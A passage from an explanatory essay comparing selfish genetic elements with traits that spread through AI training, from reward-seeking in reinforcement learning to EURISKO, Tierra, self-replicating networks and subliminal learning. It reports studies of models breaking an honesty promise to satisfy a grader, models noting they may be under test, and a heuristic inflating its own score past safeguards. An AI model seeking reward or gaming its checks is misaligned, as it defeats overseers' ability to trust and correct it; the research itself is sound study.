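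Soubki and colleagues suggest countering a trait that merely accompanies reward by subtracting a penalty from the reward of outputs that show it. In the example, any penalty above 0.25 would reverse the habit's initial advantage. The designers would first have to know about the habit and be able to detect it.

### Does training make models seek reward?

Reward-seeking is one trait researchers have looked for specifically. A reward-seeking model forms some representation of what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match, even when its users or developers want something else. Every successfully trained model behaves in ways that earn reward, but that alone does not make it reward-seeking.

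*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, uses a toy model to study when reasoning about the reward should spread. Each attempt at a task uses either this reasoning or skills specific to the task. The model resembles the replicator equation, except that both approaches improve with practice and progress on one task can carry over to others. On a single task, reasoning about the reward wins if it starts out more effective or improves quickly enough to catch up.

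Task variety changes the outcome because reasoning about graders is useful on many tasks. Suppose training on one task improves this reasoning on every other task by a tenth as much as on the task itself. If the reasoning improves at a rate of 1 with a single task, it improves at a rate of 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, with 100 tasks. Task-specific skills fall behind if they carry over less well. In simulations, enough variety made reward-seeking dominate even when it started out very rare.

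The post warns against taking the details seriously. For example, the model assumes that direct improvement at a task doesn't help the reward-seeking approach to the same task. One reader objected that the model also leaves out the effort of learning to seek reward, which may not be worthwhile if the task-specific skill is needed anyway.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, puts such arguments in a more general form. Its Trait Selection Decomposition is a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several models and training set-ups. They want to give researchers measurements for comparing and testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

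The most direct measurements come from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. If a model follows the grader, each copy should shift toward the behavior its documents say the grader rewards.

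In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time after documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time after documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training when averaged over 14 coding tests, although the strength of the trend varied among tests.

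Better absorption of the documents is unlikely to explain why the tendency grew in later versions. Højmark and colleagues checked this with documents that set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, and found little or no trend. But the results come from one training run, and they don't establish how the tendency grew. Training may have amplified an existing pattern, or later versions may have become better at working out what a grader would want.

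Results from two versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, link the tendency more closely to what training rewards. Changing the documents shifted the ordinary version's behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version trained to cheat on tests for reward.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This is consistent with the toy models, since reward-seeking might have started out too rare in Olmo or the training might not have been varied enough. But o3 and Olmo differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

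Reinforcement learning increased a related trait in Olmo. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often the model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be under test. The rate was about 1% during the original training on text and rose substantially when the model learned from example answers. It collapsed during a stage that used pairs of better and worse answers, then rose again once reinforcement learning began. The rate roughly doubled between two versions that differed only in about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

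## What happens in artificial systems whose parts do copy themselves?

In reinforcement learning, a trait can spread only through the reward for whole outputs. In some other artificial systems, parts can raise their own scores, copy themselves or take over one another's space, and a few of these parts have behaved much like genetic parasites.

### A rule that took credit for discoveries

EURISKO was a program from the early 1980s that looked for new ideas in areas such as mathematics, chip design and a naval war game. Its rules, called heuristics, were pieces of code, and it could write new ones or modify old ones. The self-crediting rule mentioned in the discussion of demons was one of these. Each heuristic had a score called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, and when several applied to a task, the program could favour those with higher scores.

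*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) identifies the rule as H59, one of the first heuristics that the program wrote for itself. Its Worth rating quickly rose to 999, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. It was listing itself as a discoverer of every promising new conjecture. This kind of trick was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to the program's code, including any safeguards. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that heuristics could not modify.

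H59 met some of the conditions that transposons, drivers and cancers share. EURISKO's heuristics varied and persisted from task to task. H59 also had a local advantage, because the program recorded credit for a discovery separately from the work of making it, much as an allele's share of the gametes is separate from its carrier's fitness.

Replication is more doubtful, because Lenat reports a higher score for H59 but no extra copies. EURISKO did have a rule for generalising anything it had often used successfully, and a generalised heuristic is a modified copy, so a favoured heuristic could have been copied in this way. Lenat also gives no measure of the harm. Undeserved credit would probably have wasted the program's time, so H59 is only a probable case of defection.

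EURISKO could sometimes correct such problems itself. It once modified a heuristic called H12 by changing "and" to "or" in the test for when H12 might be relevant. The new version passed the test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the change. One of them, against replacing "and" with "or" in such tests, became permanent. This rule worked rather like a suppressor gene, except that the program wrote it in response to a particular failure.

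### Parasites among competing programs

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) studied evolution using Tierra, a simulated computer whose programs contained instructions for copying themselves. He started with a single program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000. The program measured its own length, reserved some space, copied itself there and set the copy running. Random errors altered some copies. Once the memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs, starting mostly with those that were old or made many errors.

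Programs in Tierra used short patterns to mark sections of their code. Changing one instruction could turn the pattern at the start of the copying routine into the pattern for the end of the program. A program with this error measured its length as 45 instructions, so it left the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring could still multiply by running a neighbour's copying routine, because Tierra stopped programs from overwriting their neighbours' code but let them run it. Parasites like this usually appeared within the first few million instructions the system executed.

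The parasitic programs depended on complete host programs to copy themselves, just as short retrotransposons depend on the enzymes of longer ones. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and died, which allowed the hosts to recover. Some hosts with 79 instructions were resistant until a parasite with 51 instructions got around their resistance.

Other hosts evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran the copying routine of one of these "hyper-parasites", the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its location and size with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor then made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct and left a community of closely related programs. Some of these, 61 instructions long, came to rely on neighbours of the same kind to pass control back to them. Cheaters only 27 instructions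 long then appeared between the neighbours and captured control as it passed.

Tierra's parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them for memory and processor time. Parasites and hosts were separate programs, and the memory they shared had no task of its own for parasites to disrupt. Parasites could even preserve variety. Ray ran a community of 20 host sizes without mutation, and only the eight smallest remained after 30 million instructions. When he added a parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after 35 million.

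### Replicators that arise from random code

Ray wrote his first replicator by hand. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started instead with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. In each round, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could rewrite itself, then separated the two halves. Only 10 of the 256 possible bytes were instructions, and the system did not reward any behaviour. Even so, self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds.

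Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off random mutation. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22% when the researchers added one handwritten replicator at the start, so the starting programs rarely contained a successful replicator. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

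A later study from the same Google team qualified this. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test for individual replicators to separate the first appearance of one from its takeover. In a variant of the original system, the first replicator appeared after an average of 5 million tested programs, compared with 29 million for completely random bytes. But making half of the random bytes instructions reduced the number for random bytes to 450,000, and further adjusting the mix of bytes reduced it to 94,000. Interaction between programs was therefore not an especially good way to find replicators.

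Takeover required interaction, however, because a program cannot overwrite another that it never runs with. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far copied pieces could combine into longer ones, replicators still appeared but did not take over. Similarly, a part of a neural network that by chance became able to copy itself would also need a way to write itself over other parts before it could take over.

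Replicators may also be too long to arise by chance. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one kind of instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write took 60 bytes. No replicator arose from random programs in billions of executions, although a handwritten one often took over quickly.

The same researchers also tried a single tape of 65,536 bytes, not divided into programs. In one version, effective replicators usually appeared after about a minute, or 180 billion instructions. These replicators are closer to transposons in a genome because they are stretches of one larger object. But the tape has no task either, so the replicators could fill it without making it worse at anything.

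### A network built from self-replicating networks

Illium, Zorn and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators*, gave a task to an "organism network", which resembles an ordinary neural network except that a small "particle network" takes the place of each weight. A weight of 0.7 turns an input of 2 into 1.4, and a particle network has to learn to do the same multiplication. It also trains to reproduce its own weights.

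A particle network has only one output, so it reproduces its weights one at a time. For each weight, the first four inputs are the weight's value and three numbers that describe its position, and the fifth is zero. The output should equal the weight's value. The particle counts as a replicator if it reproduces every weight to within a small margin, such as 0.00001. The researchers exclude networks whose weights are all zero, which would pass automatically because they always output zero. When the particle works for the larger network, the first four inputs are zero and the fifth is the signal it must multiply.

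The two objectives need not conflict in principle. In the first experiment the particles are linear, so each one reduces to

output = *a* × value + *b* × layer + *c* × cell + *d* × place + *m* × signal.

Replication is perfect if *a* is 1 and *b*, *c* and *d* are 0. The larger network needs only the right value of *m*, which can then be anything.

The conflict comes from training, because *a* and *m* depend on some of the same weights. Suppose *a* = *ph* and *m* = *qh*, where *h* is a shared weight, *p* and *h* are 1, and *q* is 0.5. Replication is perfect because *a* is 1, but *m* is 0.5 and the task requires 0.8. With a signal of 1 and a step size of 0.1, one step on the task raises *h* by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.015. This raises *a* to 1.015, so the particle reproduces each weight with an error of 1.5%, far outside the margin for a weight of ordinary size. Further steps on replication can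 correct this by adjusting *p*.

Illium and colleagues first trained the particles on one objective and then on the other, but the switch badly disrupted what the particles had learned, so the researchers alternated between the two instead. The first task was to add two numbers, with 25 steps of replication training for every batch of additions. The larger network learned to add, and all the particles gradually became replicators. The researchers then read off each particle's multiplier by giving it a signal of 1. An ordinary network with those multipliers as its weights gave almost exactly the same answers.

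The second task was to recognise handwritten digits in 15-by-15-pixel images. This time the network had more layers, with nonlinear steps between them, and the particles took five replication steps for every task step. The network classified more than 80% of the test images correctly, which is modest for this task, and only about a quarter of the particles became replicators.

The researchers then replaced all the replicators with networks that output zero, and accuracy hardly changed. Doing the same to the other particles destroyed the whole network's ability to classify digits. Most replicators received their signals from pixels near the edges of the image, which are usually blank.

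The replicators' position suggests why they specialised. The slope of the task's loss with respect to a particle's multiplier is proportional to the signal the particle receives, so a particle attached to a blank pixel gets almost no training on the task, and nothing disturbs its training on replication. The researchers added faint noise to the images to check that the replicators were not simply idle, but its magnitude was only 0.0001, so the slopes would still have been tiny. The replicators probably didn't escape the shared task through competition, since the task had little effect on them where they were.

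The replicators also did not spread. A replicator outputs its own weights, but no part of the system writes them into another particle, and the number of particles is fixed. Removing the replicators did not reveal any harm from them. Training on replication may still have reduced the network's overall accuracy, which one could test by training the same network on the images alone.

Allowing replicators to overwrite other particles would supply the missing condition. Suppose they make up a fraction *q* of the particles. Each overwrites a randomly chosen particle at rate *r*, and training on the task turns replicators back into useful particles at rate *s*. Then *q* changes at the rate

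*rq*(1 − *q*) − *sq*.

A rare replicator spreads if *r* is greater than *s*, and the replicators' share of the network, *q*, settles at 1 − *s*/*r*. With *r* at 0.2 and *s* at 0.05, replicators would make up three quarters of the network. The digit network would probably fail well before that, since it couldn't work without its other particles.

### Neural networks that compete for territory

Parts gain space at one another's expense in some recent work on neural cellular automata. A neural cellular automaton is a grid in which a small network repeatedly updates each cell according to the cells around it. In *Petri Dish NCA*, Zhang, Risi and Darlow (2025) put several such networks on the same grid and trained them continuously as they competed. Sakana AI's summary of the work, *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata*, describes the networks as learning to replicate themselves and grow.

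*Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes neural networks that compete for cells. Each network proposes changes to nearby cells, including attack and defence values that determine its strength in each cell. Its share of a cell is proportional to *e* raised to the power of that strength, and it keeps the cell only if its share is above 0.4. For example, if one network has a strength of 1, and a second network and the random background both have a strength of 0, their shares are about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so only the first network keeps the cell. Each network's loss is the negative logarithm of its total territory, so gradient descent trains it to expand.

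*Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) cites this system as evidence that ecological dynamics can emerge under gradient descent. But the competitors train on separate losses, like the two halves of an adversarial network, and in Zhang and colleagues' version the grid as a whole has no loss of its own. The same is true of Sakana AI's *Digital Ecosystems*, a follow-up that lets users change the rules while the networks compete.

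Without further control, these grids often freeze, dissolve into noise or end up with a single network filling every cell. Berdica and colleagues therefore added selection among grids. In one experiment, they ran 30 grids with seven networks each and scored every grid on how much its behaviour differed from that of earlier grids and the other current ones. They periodically replaced the lowest-scoring grids with modified copies of high-scoring ones.

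This gives the competition two levels of selection, as in the Price equation. A network that fills its grid has done as well as possible on its own loss function, but the grid is now monotonous and likely to score low. If it does, the program replaces the grid, and the network disappears with it. With this selection in place, the grids kept producing new patterns, including groups of cells that ejected small clusters to colonise distant areas. Of the systems described here, this one most resembles the worms with selfish mitochondria, except that its designers wrote both levels of selection into the program.

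### What common training methods copy

Berdica and colleagues adapted their selection among grids from population-based training, a 2017 method for training many models side by side. At intervals, the training program replaces low-scoring models with copies of high-scoring ones, including their weights and training settings, and then slightly changes some of the settings. Because the program copies whole models, a harmful part can spread as part of a good model, but it is copied only as often as the model's other parts, and a copy that later loses it will have an advantage.

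Training settings, such as the learning rate, are inherited more independently. In Berdica and colleagues' version, each setting of a new grid has an equal chance of coming from the successful parent or from the grid that the new one replaces. This resembles fair meiosis, because the odds are the same for every setting, whatever its value.

Model merging combines several models into one, usually models trained separately from the same starting point. An engineer chooses what to combine, or a search program selects it by testing the results. The simplest method averages the weights, so a change found in only one of two models enters the merged model at half strength, whether it is useful or not. Other methods take whole layers from different models, so individual layers can spread between models.

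If layers are chosen by test scores, a layer that makes models worse will usually be rejected. The risk is greater when a merging rule uses something other than performance. For example, some methods discard small changes to the weights and keep large ones. A part that changed a lot during training could then enter merged models more often than its usefulness justified. Testing each merged model would limit this only where the tests could detect the harm.

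Engineers can also enlarge a network by duplicating its neurons or layers, which gives a part extra copies inside the same whole. For example, if a neuron sends its output to the next layer through a weight of 0.8, an engineer can replace it with two identical neurons, each with an outgoing weight of 0.4, without changing the network's output. The loss has the same slope with respect to each new weight as it had with respect to the original, so the total of the two weights changes twice as much at every training step. Copying therefore gives the neuron more influence over what the network learns next, though only in directions that lower the loss.

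This is not yet like a transposon, because the engineer normally decides in advance which parts to duplicate. To be like one, a neuron would have to affect how many times it is copied. A rule that always duplicated the most active neurons would make this possible, since a neuron can be very active without being very useful.

### Traits that pass through a model's outputs

A trait can also move from one model to another without anyone copying weights. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers with no visible connection to owls. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

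A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by small amounts *d*ᵢ. For any input, let *g*ᵢ be the slope of the model's output with respect to weight *i*. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about

*D* = sum of *g*ᵢ*d*ᵢ over all weights.

If the loss is half of *D*², one training step changes each of the student's weights by η*Dg*ᵢ. Multiplying each change by *d*ᵢ and adding the results gives η*D*², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. This applies to the weights as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that every trait will transfer. If the models started from different weights, the differences would generally be too large for the calculation to hold.

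Developers choose the teacher model and filter its outputs, but they can't remove a trait by reading the data if the data show no sign of it. A trait that lowers a model's performance could therefore pass to the next model if the teacher was good in other ways.

To spread as a meiotic driver does, the trait would also need to gain a larger share of the training data. Suppose developers train each new generation of models on outputs from the previous one, and a trait makes a model produce three acceptable examples for every one from a model without it. If one model of each kind supplies the data, the model with the trait produces 75% of the examples. If 75% of the new models then acquired the trait, *k* would be 0.75 in the condition 2*kw* > 1, and a rare trait could spread as long as models with it were more than two thirds as likely as others to become teachers. The owl experiments show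 that a trait can pass from teacher to student, but not that any trait has gained a larger share of the data in this way.
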